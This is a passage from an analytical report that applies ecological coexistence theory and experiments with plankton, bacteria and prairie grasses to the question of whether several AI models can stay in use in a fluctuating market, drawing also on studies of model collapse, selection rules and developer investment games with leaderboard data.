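When a tenth of users choose again each period, the rare model can survive if it is about half as attractive to users as its rival, but any constant disadvantage eliminates it when all users choose again. The rare model grows fastest when the share choosing again is between these extremes and very low rates. At 1 per cent, it could survive a large disadvantage, but so few users switch models, in good periods or bad, that it would take more than 60 periods to double its share.

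This result depends heavily on three assumptions. The most questionable is that people are more likely to adopt a model that is already popular. This fits users who follow their colleagues' recommendations, much as the simulated users in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* copied their peers, but not buyers who compare every model on a price list. If choices depended on pull alone, a model with no users would win a fifth of the choices even in its bad periods, and it would leave the market only if its developer withdrew it.

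In the calculation, all users also face the same conditions at the same time. *Coexistence in spatiotemporally fluctuating environments* (Johnson and Hastings, 2022) shows that the lottery model can produce a storage effect without any surviving adults if conditions vary from place to place as well as over time. In the market, suppose everyone chooses again each period, but at any moment half of the countries favour one model and half favour the other. If a model's worldwide share determines its starting position in every country, the rare model's share is multiplied each period by 2.125, the average of 4 and ¼. The good and bad results no longer cancel, because they are averaged across countries instead of multiplied together over time.

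Finally, the conditions have to recur, because a strong one-way trend has no long-run average from which to calculate an invasion rate. *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (Johnson and Hastings, 2022) allows for slow trends, as long as competition plays out much faster. A lake's plankton can respond within a couple of years to a climate that changes over decades. If a period in the market is a month, a rare model with d = 0.1 needs more than two years to grow from 1 per cent of users to 10, and few of today's prices or capabilities are likely to last that long.

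### When all models respond alike

A relative pull of 4 or ¼ can arise if each model's own pull either doubles or halves, always in opposite directions. That is a response correlation of −1, the most favourable case possible. Keeping d at 0.1 and the size of each model's swings the same, a higher correlation gives these results:

| Response correlation | Growth rate when rare | Lowest multiplier that allows recovery |
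|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.092 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0.046 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.009 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

As ρ rises, the growth rate falls in proportion to 1 − ρ, as in the formula for symmetric species. For this market the formula becomes d(1 − d)(1 − ρ)σ², which gives 0.086 for the top row, close to the exact 0.092, even though the formula is derived for small fluctuations and these are large.

At a correlation of 0.8, the protection has almost gone. The rare model can stay in use despite a disadvantage of about 9 per cent, compared with 51 per cent in the best case. High correlations seem to be common in nature. Johnson and colleagues reviewed 24 studies that looked for the storage effect, covering 16 communities of species. Among the 11 natural communities with enough information, responses were positively correlated in eight, roughly uncorrelated in two and negatively correlated in one. Most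 plants grow better with warmth and rain, so a good year for one is usually a fairly good year for its neighbours.

AI models also share many of the conditions that affect their use. Cheaper computing helps every developer, and a rule that covers all general-purpose models burdens every developer. An outage at one provider, a price rise by one developer or a national ban on one company's models instead moves users from one model to another. Protection for a rare model depends on the fluctuations that models don't share, so the market's overall turbulence is a poor guide to it. Response correlation is also separate from error correlation, since use of two models could move in opposite directions after every price change even if both get the same cases wrong.

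Adding more competitors weakens the storage effect further. In the symmetric lottery model, its strength is inversely proportional to the number of established species, because one species' good year raises competition less when there are many species. The effect can in principle support any number of species on one resource, but a rare AI model facing ten equal rivals would get a tenth of the help it gets against one, and a small handicap could be enough to eliminate it.

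### Are loyal users essential?

Johnson and colleagues give examples to show that a durable stage of life, such as long-lived adults or dormant seeds, is neither necessary nor sufficient for fluctuations to protect a rare species. The lottery model can suggest that a species needs such a stage to survive until conditions improve. The equivalent for AI would be that a model needs loyal users.

One example without such a stage is a model of phytoplankton in which growth per head is uptake rate times nitrogen, minus a death rate. The uptake rate fluctuates, and because it multiplies the nitrogen, there is buffering: a nitrogen shortage reduces a species' growth more when its uptake rate is high. Hening and Nguyen's two species on one resource follow an equation of the same form, and neither has a dormant or long-lived stage.

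Johnson and colleagues also looked for the interaction in the field, using 11,187 plants of 19 species over eight growing seasons at Caracoles Ranch in southern Spain. They compared fruit production with soil moisture and the number of neighbouring plants. For all but one species, crowding reduced fruit production less when the soil was dry. That interaction doesn't depend on seeds surviving in the ground. The finding is good evidence for one ingredient of the storage effect, but the team did not calculate the size of the effect, so it doesn't prove that fluctuation lets those species coexist.

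Long-lived adults are also not enough. They don't help in a constant environment, and in a lottery model where adult survival fluctuates instead of the number of larvae, the storage effect shrinks to zero as adults become tougher.

The market equivalent is a case in which changing conditions drive existing users away but don't influence users who are choosing. Suppose the rare model loses 5 per cent of its users and its rival loses 15 per cent in half of the periods, and the figures are swapped in the other half. Everyone who leaves chooses again, and the two models have equal pull. The rare model then grows by 10 per cent in good periods and shrinks by 10 per cent in bad ones, which leaves it with 99 per cent of its users after one of each. Neither model can recover from rarity, even though at least 85 per cent of each model's users stay in every period. (If users moved continuously instead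 of in steps, the gains and losses would cancel exactly.) The resource equations in the previous section gave the same result for price rises of this kind.

A rare species' own buffering can weaken its storage effect, although it is also commonly believed to help. By the standard definition, the rare species' storage effect in the two-species lottery model, adjusted for its sensitivity to competition, is proportional to s₂ − ρs₁, where s₁ is the adult survival of the rare species and s₂ is that of its established rival. If the correlation ρ is positive, higher adult survival in the rare species makes its own storage effect smaller. For example, when ρ is 0.5 and the rival's survival is 0.9, raising the rare species' survival from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers s₂ − ρs₁ from 0.65 to 0.45.

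This is less of a problem for the market reading than it sounds, because the combined effect of all the fluctuations on the rare species still rises with that species' own survival. The same calculation shows that this total, which includes parts that the standard definition assigns elsewhere, is proportional to s₁(1 − ρ). The average storage effect across both species also rises with survival. So in a market where changing conditions mainly influence users who are choosing, it does help coexistence if most users stay put. But a count of loyal users can't establish that any actual market is of that kind.

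Johnson and colleagues recommend that ecologists look for the interaction directly, with a regression that lets the effect of competition vary with conditions. The same method would work for AI models, to test whether a model loses fewer users to a strong rival in its bad months than in its good ones. If the loss is the same in both, buffering is absent, however many users renew their subscriptions.

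Loyal users also protect a rare model during a run of bad periods. This protection is separate from the storage effect, which, as Johnson and colleagues stress, does not measure it. After ten consecutive bad periods, a rare model in the invented market keeps 46 per cent of its users if a tenth of users choose again each period, but only about one in a million if everyone does. Adler (2008), in *Environmental Variation, Stochastic Extinction, and Competitive Coexistence*, set out to reconcile two effects of variation, which can protect a weaker competitor from exclusion while raising the risk that it dies out by chance.

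### Competitors that suit steady or unsteady supply

Fluctuation can also protect a rare competitor through *relative nonlinearity*, which can work even when all competitors respond to the weather in the same way. In *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory*, Johnson and Hastings describe it as specialising on a resource's variability rather than its average level. They consider it more likely to promote coexistence than ecologists first thought.

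Suppose two AI services compete for new customers. Service A has limited computing capacity and can accept at most 100 a month. Service B has no limit, but its product is slightly worse, so it can sign up only 90 of every 100 customers available. If 100 customers arrive every month, A can sign up 100 and B 90. If 50 and 150 arrive in alternate months, A can sign up 50 and then 100, an average of 75, while B still averages 90. Fluctuation therefore gives B the advantage, even though the average number of customers arriving each month is the same.

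That difference alone does not keep both services in business. If the supply of customers varied by the same amount whichever service dominated, the service better suited to that amount of variation would win. For each service to recover when it is rare, supply must become less steady when A dominates and steadier when B does. A might cause that by turning customers away in busy months, so that they all return together later, while B would clear the queue as it formed. Hening and Nguyen found that two species can share a resource if one of them gains less from extra supply when supply is already plentiful, a result that relies on the same kind of curve. AI services do have capacity limits, but it is only a guess that the dominant service affects how steady the supply of customers is.

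## Experiments with organisms and with populations of models

Experiments can show whether a mechanism that is possible in examples with invented users or weather also operates in real competitors. Many small organisms breed within hours or days, so biologists can run these experiments quickly. They change the conditions on a schedule, count the competitors, and compare the counts with those from populations in constant conditions.

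### Water fleas at changing temperatures

Einum, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of environmental variation on stable coexistence of competitors*, put equal numbers of two species of water flea, *Daphnia magna* and *Daphnia pulex*, in each of 46 glass jars. Both are tiny crustaceans that filter algae from the water. Fifteen jars stayed at 17 °C, 16 moved every week between 14 and 20 °C, and 15 moved every week between 10 and 24 °C, so all the jars had nearly the same average temperature. The animals take roughly 7 to 15 days to mature, so most of those in the jars that changed temperature lived through at least one shift before they first bred. The team sampled the jars weekly from the fourth week until the experiment ended, after 55 days for some jars and 69 for the others.

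*D. pulex* outnumbered *D. magna* under all three regimes, but by less when the temperature varied. To find out why, the team fitted a version of the Lotka–Volterra equations to the changes in numbers. In these equations, *D. magna* can recover from rarity if each *D. pulex* crowds it less than it crowds other *D. pulex*. The first two rows below give those two crowding effects per individual:

| | Constant 17 °C | 14 and 20 °C | 10 and 24 °C |
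|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of *D. pulex* on itself | 0.0017 | 0.0019 | 0.0027 |
| Effect of *D. pulex* on *D. magna* | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
| Niche overlap | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Parameter draws that allow coexistence | 91% | 97% | 99.9% |

Niche overlap combines these two effects with the two that *D. magna* exerts. It is 0 if the species share no resources and 1 if their niches are identical.

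Coexistence was already the best estimate at a constant 17 °C, since 0.0014 is less than 0.0017. But the margin was small and the estimates are uncertain, so Einum and colleagues drew 500,000 sets of coefficients from the range their data allowed. Of these sets, 91 per cent permitted coexistence. That percentage measures confidence in the estimates, not the share of jars in which *D. magna* would survive. The same is true of the percentages from their simulations, in which *D. magna* died out in about 5 per cent of runs under constant conditions and in fewer than 0.01 per cent under the largest swings.

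The paper doesn't report an invasion rate, but its fitted equation implies one. With *D. pulex* established, a rare *D. magna* population would grow by about 0.03 per day at constant temperature and 0.08 per day under the largest temperature swings, so it would double in 9 days instead of 22. Variation seems to have helped *D. magna* mainly by hurting *D. pulex*, the leading species. The maximum growth rate of *D. pulex* fell from 0.186 to 0.146 per day, and competition among its own members increased. In the best model, temperature variation had no effect on the coefficients for *D. magna*.

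This is good evidence that a variable environment can improve a weaker competitor's position, but much weaker evidence for the storage effect. The experiment had no jars at a constant 10 or 24 °C, so it can't separate the effect of alternation from that of spending time at those temperatures. Einum and colleagues couldn't identify the mechanism either. The two species may perform differently across temperatures, or the temperature may have changed the bacteria and algae they eat. This is a common problem. According to *Coexistence research requires more interdisciplinary communication*, experimenters who study the storage effect rarely design their work to test for both buffering and covariance.

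The shifts were also regular, whereas the theorems on random switching concern irregular ones. In addition, each species came from a single clone. Earlier work does suggest the same conclusion, however. Einum and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which one of the two species always died out under constant conditions, and outdoor tanks in which extinction was rare over a whole season.

### Bacteria that do as well with the average

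Abreu, Andersen Woltz and colleagues (2020), in *Microbial communities display alternative stable states in a fluctuating environment*, ran the comparison that the water-flea experiment lacked. They grew pairs of soil bacteria in small wells and, every 24 hours, moved a little of each culture into fresh food and discarded the rest. Moving a tenth of the culture dilutes it 10-fold, and moving a ten-thousandth dilutes it 10,000-fold. Dilution therefore acts as a death rate that the experimenters control.

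The slow-growing *Pseudomonas veronii* eliminated the fast-growing *Pseudomonas putida* when cultures were diluted 10-fold each day, and the fast grower won when they were diluted 10,000-fold, whatever the starting proportions. When the researchers alternated between the two dilutions, only one species survived in each well, and the starting proportions determined which. They had expected a single outcome, either the same winner every time or stable coexistence.

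A bigger starting share helped, but a majority was neither necessary nor always enough. When the dilutions averaged about 316, *P. putida* had to start with somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent of the cells to win. When they averaged 1,000, a starting share of between 10 and 30 per cent was the dividing line. (These are geometric averages, because dilution multiplies: the average of 10 and 10,000 is the square root of 100,000.)

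Abreu and colleagues then applied a constant intermediate dilution, and the winner again depended on the starting proportions, so the alternation itself had no special effect. Their version of the Lotka–Volterra equations subtracts the death rate δ from the growth rate regardless of crowding. A rare species' long-run growth therefore depends only on the average of δ, much as in the earlier case where growth was conditions minus competition.

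The death rate still matters because it weakens a slow grower more than a fast one. If rᵢ and rⱼ are the two species' maximum growth rates and αᵢⱼ is the effect of species j on species i without deaths, relative to i's effect on itself, the adjusted effect is:

αᵢⱼ × (1 − δ/rⱼ) ÷ (1 − δ/rᵢ)

A species can recover from rarity only if this number is below 1. Take an invented slow species with a growth rate of 1 and a fast one with a growth rate of 2. Without deaths, the effect of the fast species on the slow one is 0.8 and the reverse effect is 1.8. Adding deaths gives:

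| Death rate | Effect of fast on slow | Effect of slow on fast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | Slow species wins |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Starting numbers decide |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.6 | Fast species wins |

Alternating equally between 0.2 and 0.8 gives the same average as a constant 0.5. Under this alternation, neither species can recover from rarity, even though each environment clearly favors one of them.

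The two effects in each row multiply to 1.44. A higher death rate raises one effect and lowers the other by the same factor, so the product stays the same. If the product were below 1, the two species would coexist at intermediate death rates. Abreu and colleagues found such a pair in *P. veronii* and another fast grower, *Enterobacter aerogenes*, which survived together both under alternating dilutions and at the constant average. A community of all three species ended in one of two states, each with two survivors, and the outcomes were again the same under alternating and constant dilution.

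This matters when several AI models are in use in a turbulent market. If a recession makes every model lose some users regardless of competition, the average loss could explain the variety even without fluctuations around that average. The same turbulence could also reduce the market to one model, whichever had a large enough head start.

Average conditions don't always predict the outcome under fluctuating ones. Abreu and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which two microalgae coexisted when the temperature changed, but not when it was held at the average. Temperature can change how fast organisms grow and how strongly they compete, and these effects are multiplied by crowding rather than subtracted from growth.

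### Swings that are too large or too slow

A harsh period can eliminate a species even when the community should persist on average. Another of the bacterial pairs should have coexisted, with the rarer species at about 20 per cent. But when the team alternated 100-fold and 1,000,000-fold dilutions, the rarer species disappeared from most cultures, possibly because the heavier dilution left so few cells that sometimes none belonged to the rarer species.

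Siegel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Phytoplankton competition and resilience under fluctuating temperature*, looked for the largest temperature swing under which two diatom species could continue to coexist. They first held mixed cultures for ten days at 18.6 °C, a temperature at which neither species gained on the other. For the next 20 days they alternated the temperature daily around that point, testing 17 sizes of swing from ±1.4 to ±11.4 °C. The proportions of the two species changed little with swings up to about ±8.2 °C, but with larger swings *Thalassiosira pseudonana* began to displace *Phaeodactylum tricornutum*. In cultures short of nitrogen, where the two species were evenly matched at 25.2 °C, the threshold was only ±5.9 °C.

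Siegel and colleagues call the initial state stable coexistence, but it doesn't meet this report's definition. They started cultures at ratios of 1:2, 1:1 and 2:1, and found no significant drift in the ratio before the temperature swings began. Two species that grow equally fast would also keep their ratio, even if the rarer one had no tendency to recover. The experiment is better evidence that temperature swings can slow changes in the ratio, since warm days helped one species and cool days helped the other. At constant temperatures, a shift of 1.5 °C away from the balance point changed the ratio by half within ten days, while alternating temperatures did so only when the swings exceeded ±8.5 °C.

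The timing of fluctuations matters as well as their size. Nguyen, Lara-Gutiérrez and Stocker (2020), in *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals*, review an experiment with the bacteria *Acinetobacter johnsonii* and *P. putida*. On one food source, *A. johnsonii* released a by-product that *P. putida* ate. On the other, the two species competed and *P. putida* had the advantage. Both survived for six days when the food changed every one to three days, but *A. johnsonii* died out when it changed every four or five days, because a single period of competition was long enough to eliminate it. At these slower rates the food changed only once in six days, so the experiment tests survival through one bad period more than long-run recovery.

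In a longer version of the experiment, however, *A. johnsonii* seemed stable for 12 days of daily food changes and then crashed to extinction within another seven. Nguyen and colleagues report that *P. putida* had repeatedly acquired mutations that made it grow faster and produce more cells, while *A. johnsonii* had acquired none over the first 100 generations. Both species could persist over the same period in a constant environment. The changing food supply protected the weaker competitor only until its rival improved, which is a serious reason for caution in any comparison with AI models.

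### Two grasslands, two answers

A natural experiment on wild plants in fluctuating weather ran for much longer. From the 1930s, researchers near Hays, Kansas, mapped every plant in a set of permanent one-metre-square plots each year for more than three decades. The period included the driest year on record there, with 226 mm of rain and snow, and the wettest, with 1,122 mm.

Adler, HilleRisLambers and colleagues (2006), in *Climate variability has a stabilizing effect on the coexistence of prairie grasses*, used the maps to measure the storage effect in three common grasses. They divided the plots into two-centimetre squares and estimated for each year how likely each species was to keep a square or spread into a new one, given its neighbours. Some plants lived for 20 years or more. The species' good years coincided only partly, with correlations of 0.17, 0.17 and 0.44 between pairs. Crowding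 harmed all three species more in good years than in bad ones, as the storage effect requires.

The team then simulated each grass as a rare newcomer among the other two. In one set of simulations, conditions varied as they had in Kansas, and in the other, every year was average. All three grasses grew much faster when rare in the variable climate. Hairy grama and little bluestem declined in the constant climate and increased in the variable one, so the model predicts that they would disappear from this community without the variation. Sideoats grama increased in both climates, but twice as fast in the variable one.

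This study comes closer than any of the laboratory experiments above to the test the theory requires, because it estimates growth from rarity with and without fluctuation. Its weakness is that the constant climate existed only in the simulation, so the result for little bluestem under steady Kansas weather could not be checked in the field.

In *Weak effect of climate variability on coexistence in a sagebrush steppe community*, Adler, HilleRisLambers and Levine (2009) applied the same method to three grasses and a shrub in Idaho, using maps made between 1929 and 1957, and got a different result. For the three grasses, growth from rarity was no higher in a variable climate than in a constant one, and the shrub gained only slightly. This was despite the plants meeting two of the conditions for a storage effect: they were also long-lived, and their good years coincided even less than in Kansas,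 with correlations between −0.22 and 0.44.

Idaho lacked a strong link between good years and strong competition. A more negative covariance between the two means a stronger stabilising link, and it ranged from −0.02 to −0.13 in Idaho, compared with −0.50 to −1.12 in Kansas. The weather doesn't obviously explain the gap, since annual precipitation varied by 23.5 per cent around its average in Idaho and by 27 per cent in Kansas. The Idaho plants responded less, with a variance in yearly growth of 0.11 to 0.30, against 0.58 to 1.07 in Kansas.

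Adler and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the dominant Idaho plants devote much of their resources to survival, so they lose little in bad years but can't expand much in good ones. In the invented market for AI models, users who rarely reconsidered their choice had a similar effect. Researchers would therefore learn little about coexistence from a record of fluctuating prices unless they also measured how strongly users respond.

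The Idaho plants probably coexist for reasons other than climate fluctuation. Three of the four could recover from rarity in the simulated constant climate, perhaps because grasses and shrubs draw water from different depths. *Coexistence of perennial plants* reaches a similar conclusion from a model of sagebrush steppe. Every species in that model could recover when rare, and mechanisms that don't depend on fluctuation contributed more to the recovery than variation over time did.

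### Language models that learn from each other's text

Experiments with populations of AI models have mostly had a different purpose. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested whether variety among models slows *model collapse*, the decline in quality that occurs when models train repeatedly on model-generated text. They measured diversity as the effective number of distinct models, a measure taken from ecology.

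Hodel and West began with identical copies of a small language model and a fixed amount of text from Wikipedia. In one version, a single model trained on all the text. In the others, 2, 4 or 16 models each trained on a separate, equal share. Every model then wrote continuations of the passages in its share. Hodel and West pooled everything the models had written, shuffled it, and divided it equally among the models as the training text for the next round.

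After each of ten rounds, they measured every model's *perplexity* on the same human-written text. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the words that come next. They ran the experiment with small models from two families, OPT and GPT-2. Each model had about 125 million parameters (adjustable numbers).

A single model trained on all the data was best at first but deteriorated quickly. Sixteen models started badly, because each had only a sixteenth of the text, and then improved. The best number of models therefore depended on how many rounds the average score covered. A single model had the best average over the first three rounds for OPT and the first two for GPT-2, while four models had the best average over all ten. When the OPT experiment was extended to 20 rounds, the best number was higher still.

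The result held under several changes. With a larger, 350-million-parameter OPT model, the best number of models over ten rounds rose from 4 to 16, because the single large model collapsed more severely. Replacing a tenth of the machine-written text with original text each round improved the scores but barely changed the best number. Making the models' writing more random also had little effect on it.

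Hodel and West propose that a model learns little from text that resembles its own output. Text from a model with different training can still contain something new, so exchange between unlike models slows the decline. Splitting the data also means that each model trains on less of the degraded text, so the design changes the number of models and the amount of text per model together. Follow-up analyses suggested that neither change alone explains the pattern, but Hodel and West's explanation remains a hypothesis.

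The experiment is useful for the question of monoculture mainly because it shows that a short test would have favoured the single model, whose disadvantage appeared only later. It gives less evidence about whether different models make different mistakes, because Hodel and West averaged the models' separate scores and did not check whether they failed on the same passages. Their diversity measure gives each model equal weight, so it always equals the number of models. Sixteen models that had grown almost identical by the tenth round would still count as 16.

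Hodel and West's study also does not test what keeps several models in use, because no model could lose users or disappear and the conditions did not alternate. All 16 models were kept for ten rounds, although they performed worst in the early rounds and customers might have abandoned them after the first.

### When the selection rule decides

An experiment on survival needs a rule that decides which competitors lose. Evolutionary computation, a branch of computing in which programs or models compete on tests and the winners become parents of the next generation, has many such rules. One of them, *lexicase selection*, puts the tests in a new random order every time it picks a parent. Only the candidates that do best on the first test remain. Of those, only the best on the second test remain, and so on until one candidate is left or the tests run out. If several candidates are left after the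 last test, one is chosen at random.

An invented example shows how this affects specialists. Suppose 1,000 programs take two tests, one in arithmetic and one in spelling. Arithmetic specialists score 10 and 4, spelling specialists score 4 and 10, and generalists score 8 on both. If only one arithmetic specialist is left, it wins every draw in which arithmetic comes first. That is about half of the draws, so it becomes the parent of about 500 of the next 1,000 programs, which is close to the strongest advantage a rare program could have. The generalists never win, because some specialist always beats them on the first test.

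So shuffled tests do keep specialists alive here, but the details of the shuffling matter a great deal:

| Rule for choosing parents | What survives |
|---|---|
| New random order of tests for each parent | Both kinds of specialist |
| One random order for the whole generation | One kind of specialist |
| Highest total score | Generalists |

Under the second rule, which most resembles a fluctuating environment, every parent in a generation faces the same first test. If that test is arithmetic, all 1,000 offspring come from arithmetic specialists, and the spelling specialists are gone after one generation. The first rule preserves variety because it uses both tests in every generation. That makes it more like a market where customers have different needs than one where needs change over time.

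Under the second rule, both kinds of specialist almost always survive if only a tenth of the population is replaced in each generation. The spelling specialists then lose only a tenth of their number when arithmetic comes first, but they gain all the new places when spelling comes first, however rare they are. Adult fish and loyal users protected the rare competitor in the lottery model in the same way.

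Competition for limited credit can also preserve specialists, even if the tests never change. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI used competition for limited data in its work on model fusion, which combines existing models into new ones. For example, each set of problems might carry 100 points, shared among the models that solve it. If 99 models can solve the arithmetic problems and one can solve the spelling problems, each arithmetic model gets about 1 point and the spelling model gets 100. Because this rule rewards rare skills, the survival of specialists under it is not evidence that fluctuation protects them.

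In all of these cases a designer chose the rule and could have chosen another with the opposite result, whereas a market has no such designer. A market may behave like the first row of the table or the second, depending on whether customers want different things at the same time or all change their minds together, and on how many are choosing at any moment. We can't learn these facts about customers from an artificial population, however many generations it runs for.

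## Developers who choose what to train

In one of the bacterial experiments, a changing food supply protected *Acinetobacter johnsonii* until its rival happened to acquire useful mutations. An AI developer can make improvements deliberately, by finding out which conditions its model handles badly and training the next version to handle them. The theorems on random switching don't cover this, because they assume that competitors' traits stay the same.

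### Adding a generalist

In the example from Hening and Nguyen, two species share one resource while the environment switches between two states. Each is a *specialist*, a competitor that does best in one environment. Now add a generalist that combines the strengths of the two species:

| | Death rate | Efficiency in environment one | Efficiency in environment two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species 1 | 0.66 | 1 | 1 |
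| Species 2 | 1.00 | 1 | 5 |
| Generalist | 0.66 | 1 | 5 |

The generalist is an illustration that does not appear in Hening and Nguyen's paper, but their equations determine what happens to it. As before, growth per head is efficiency times the leftover resource, minus the death rate, and environment one is present five sixths of the time.

When species 1 is established, it leaves 0.66 of the resource. The generalist then breaks even in environment one and grows at 5 × 0.66 − 0.66 = 2.64 in environment two, so its invasion rate is 2.64 ÷ 6 = 0.44. The generalist and species 2 have the same efficiencies, so they always gain equally from the resource, but the generalist's death rate is 0.34 lower. Its invasion rate against species 2 is therefore 0.34, whether species 2 is alone or living alongside species 1.

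Once the generalist is established, neither specialist can recover, even though the environment changes exactly as it did when two species coexisted. The generalist's average growth is then zero, and species 2 always grows 0.34 more slowly than the generalist, so the invasion rate of species 2 is −0.34 at every switching speed. Species 1 needs an average leftover of 0.66. The generalist leaves at most 0.66, after a long spell of environment one, and as little as 0.13 in environment two, so the average is always too low. The invasion rate of species 1 is about −0.09 if switching is very slow and −0.26 if it is very fast.

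The original coexistence depended on species 2's single handicap, a death rate 0.34 higher than that of species 1. Species 2 matched species 1 in environment one and far surpassed it in environment two. Any competitor with the same abilities and a lower death rate will replace species 2.

Suppose instead that generality has a price, in the form of a higher death rate m. With very slow switching, the generalist leaves m in environment one and m/5 in environment two, an average of about 0.87m. Species 1 can return once this exceeds 0.66, which happens when m is above about 0.76. Faster switching raises that threshold:

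| Switching speed | Species 1 can recover if m is above | The generalist can recover if m is below |
|---|---|---|
| Very slow | 0.76 | 1.10 |
| Rates of 1 and 5 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| Very fast | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Species 1 and the generalist coexist between the two thresholds. This range disappears when switching is very fast. Species 2 remains absent as long as m is below 1.

For an AI model, a higher death rate would mean losing more users whatever the state of the market. For example, a larger model that costs more per query might lose some customers over price every month. If better engineering cut that penalty below 0.10, the cheap specialist could not return at any switching speed. Fluctuation therefore keeps two models in use here only if training cannot remove the trade-off between them.

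### A game of win rates

Whether such trade-offs last depends on what developers gain by removing them. Raman and colleagues study this with a game in which developers decide how much to invest in each of several capabilities, such as coding and mathematics. Each developer has a *production function*, which describes how its investment turns into capability. Developer i's payoff is:

average over rivals j of [Σ wₖ σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)] − cost of i's total investment

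Here θᵢₖ is how good developer i's model is at capability k, and wₖ is the weight evaluation gives that capability. The function σ turns a difference in capability into the chance that a judge prefers i's model to j's, which is one half when the two models are equally good. The first part of the payoff is therefore the model's win rate in head-to-head comparisons, like those on public leaderboards. Raman and colleagues use this win rate as a simple stand-in for relative performance and do not assume that developers actually optimize for one leaderboard.

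Developers' investments are in *equilibrium* when no developer can gain by changing only its own. If all developers have the same production function, there is an equilibrium in which they invest identically and release models with identical capabilities. They face the same rivals and the same rewards, so whatever is best for one is best for the others. Developers with nearly the same production function end up with nearly the same models, as long as the equilibrium is stable enough that small differences don't grow.

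Raman and colleagues compare models by the cosine similarity of their capability profiles. The similarity is 1 if two models have the same relative strengths, even if one is better overall, and 0 if they have no capabilities in common.

In the main example of specialisation, two developers compete on two equally weighted capabilities, and each developer is strong in a different one. Investing x units raises a developer's strong capability by log(1 + x) and its weak one by a quarter of that. Each unit costs 1/18. At equilibrium, each developer invests one unit in its strong capability and nothing in the other.

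Each model wins two thirds of comparisons in its strong field and one third in the other. A little more investment in the strong field would raise the win rate by 1/18 per unit, which equals its cost. In the weak field the return would be 1/36, half the cost. So neither developer has a reason to change its investment, and the models have no strength in common.

The same equations show what would happen if each developer became better in its weak field, perhaps by learning its rival's methods. Raman and colleagues give only the first row:

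| Efficiency in weak field, relative to strong field | Investment in strong field | Investment in weak field | Similarity of the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.16 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The specialists last until each developer is half as efficient in its weak field as in its strong one. Above that level they quickly become alike, and at 90 per cent their profiles are almost the same. Each developer wins half of all comparisons in every row, as it would if neither had invested, but either would fall behind if it stopped investing while the other continued.

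Different training methods can also produce models with similar strengths. In another example, each developer has two kinds of investment to choose from, and each kind improves both capabilities by different amounts. The evaluation gives 65 per cent of the weight to the second capability. One developer gets the most improvement in that capability per unit invested from its second kind of investment, and the other from its first. Each puts everything into the kind that works best for it. Their capabilities are about (0.022, 0.326) and (0.021, 0.292), a similarity of 0.99999.

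The weights in this game are fixed. If they fluctuated, a developer that had to invest before knowing the next weights would invest as if they always stayed at their average, because the payoff is proportional to the weights. For example, an evaluation that randomly gives coding 90 per cent of the weight in half of all periods and 10 per cent in the rest leads to the same investments as a constant 50 per cent. In this game, fluctuation in what users want therefore does nothing to preserve variety unless developers can adjust to it. If they can, they all respond to the same new weights, and only differences in their production functions keep their investments different.

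The game is sure to have an equilibrium if returns to investment diminish fast enough and extra investment never gets cheaper. Without diminishing returns, there may be no equilibrium, and the leader may keep changing even though users' preferences don't. For example, suppose two developers each have capability equal to their investment, which costs 0.1 per unit, and σ is the standard logistic curve. If one has invested nothing, the other's best investment is about 2.06, which wins 89 per cent of comparisons and leaves the rival a payoff of only 0.11. By investing 4.13, the rival would win 89 per cent itself and receive 0.47 after paying for the investment. So it overtakes the leader, which then has a reason to respond. The developers themselves would cause every change of leader in such a market, but outside conditions could appear to be the cause.

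### What leaderboard records show

Raman and colleagues compared these ideas with data from LM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They used eight categories of task, including coding, mathematics and creative writing, and took each developer's highest-rated model at each date. They then subtracted the developer's overall strength and each category's average difficulty, which left a profile of relative strengths and weaknesses.

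Raman and colleagues found that the average similarity between two developers' profiles was −0.048, almost the same as the −0.051 they got by randomly shuffling scores between developers. They read this as little evidence of a profile common to all developers. The result is only weak evidence against a common profile, because the method measures each developer against the average developer, so the similarities have to average out close to zero. If every developer neglected creative writing equally, the calculation would treat creative writing as a difficult category, and the profiles would not show the shared weakness.

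The persistence of individual strengths is more informative. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was relatively strong in every quarter or relatively weak in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was always relatively strong in creative writing, and Anthropic was always relatively weak in the English category. If each quarter's result were an independent coin toss, hardly any combinations would stay the same for all of the roughly eleven quarters. Even allowing for the fact that one model can remain a developer's best for several quarters, 29 is many more than noise would explain. Some developers also had similar strengths. OpenAI and Anthropic were relatively strong at following instructions, and Google and Meta at creative writing and long conversations.

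The average size of developers' relative strengths and weaknesses rose at first but has recently fallen, both among the 14 developers present throughout and in the full set, which included newcomers. Some trade-offs or habits therefore seem to last for two years or more, but specialisation as a whole has weakened.

Catch-up may be one reason. Raman and colleagues studied 106 cases in which one of 12 developers replaced its best model, and compared the improvement in each category with the gap between the old model and its best rival. A gap 10 points larger went with 4.8 points more improvement, a catch-up coefficient of 0.48. The coefficient was positive for 10 of the 12 developers. Rating errors could create a false catch-up pattern, because a model whose old rating was too low by chance would seem to improve. When Raman and colleagues tested this by splitting the votes at random, rating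 errors produced a coefficient of only about 0.10.

Gaps may not close completely even with a coefficient of 0.48, because the calculation allows for a different usual rate of improvement for each developer in each category. A gap can therefore shrink towards a level that differs between developers, so catch-up and lasting specialisation can exist together. With only about nine releases per developer, allowing for so many separate rates also tends to exaggerate the speed of catch-up.

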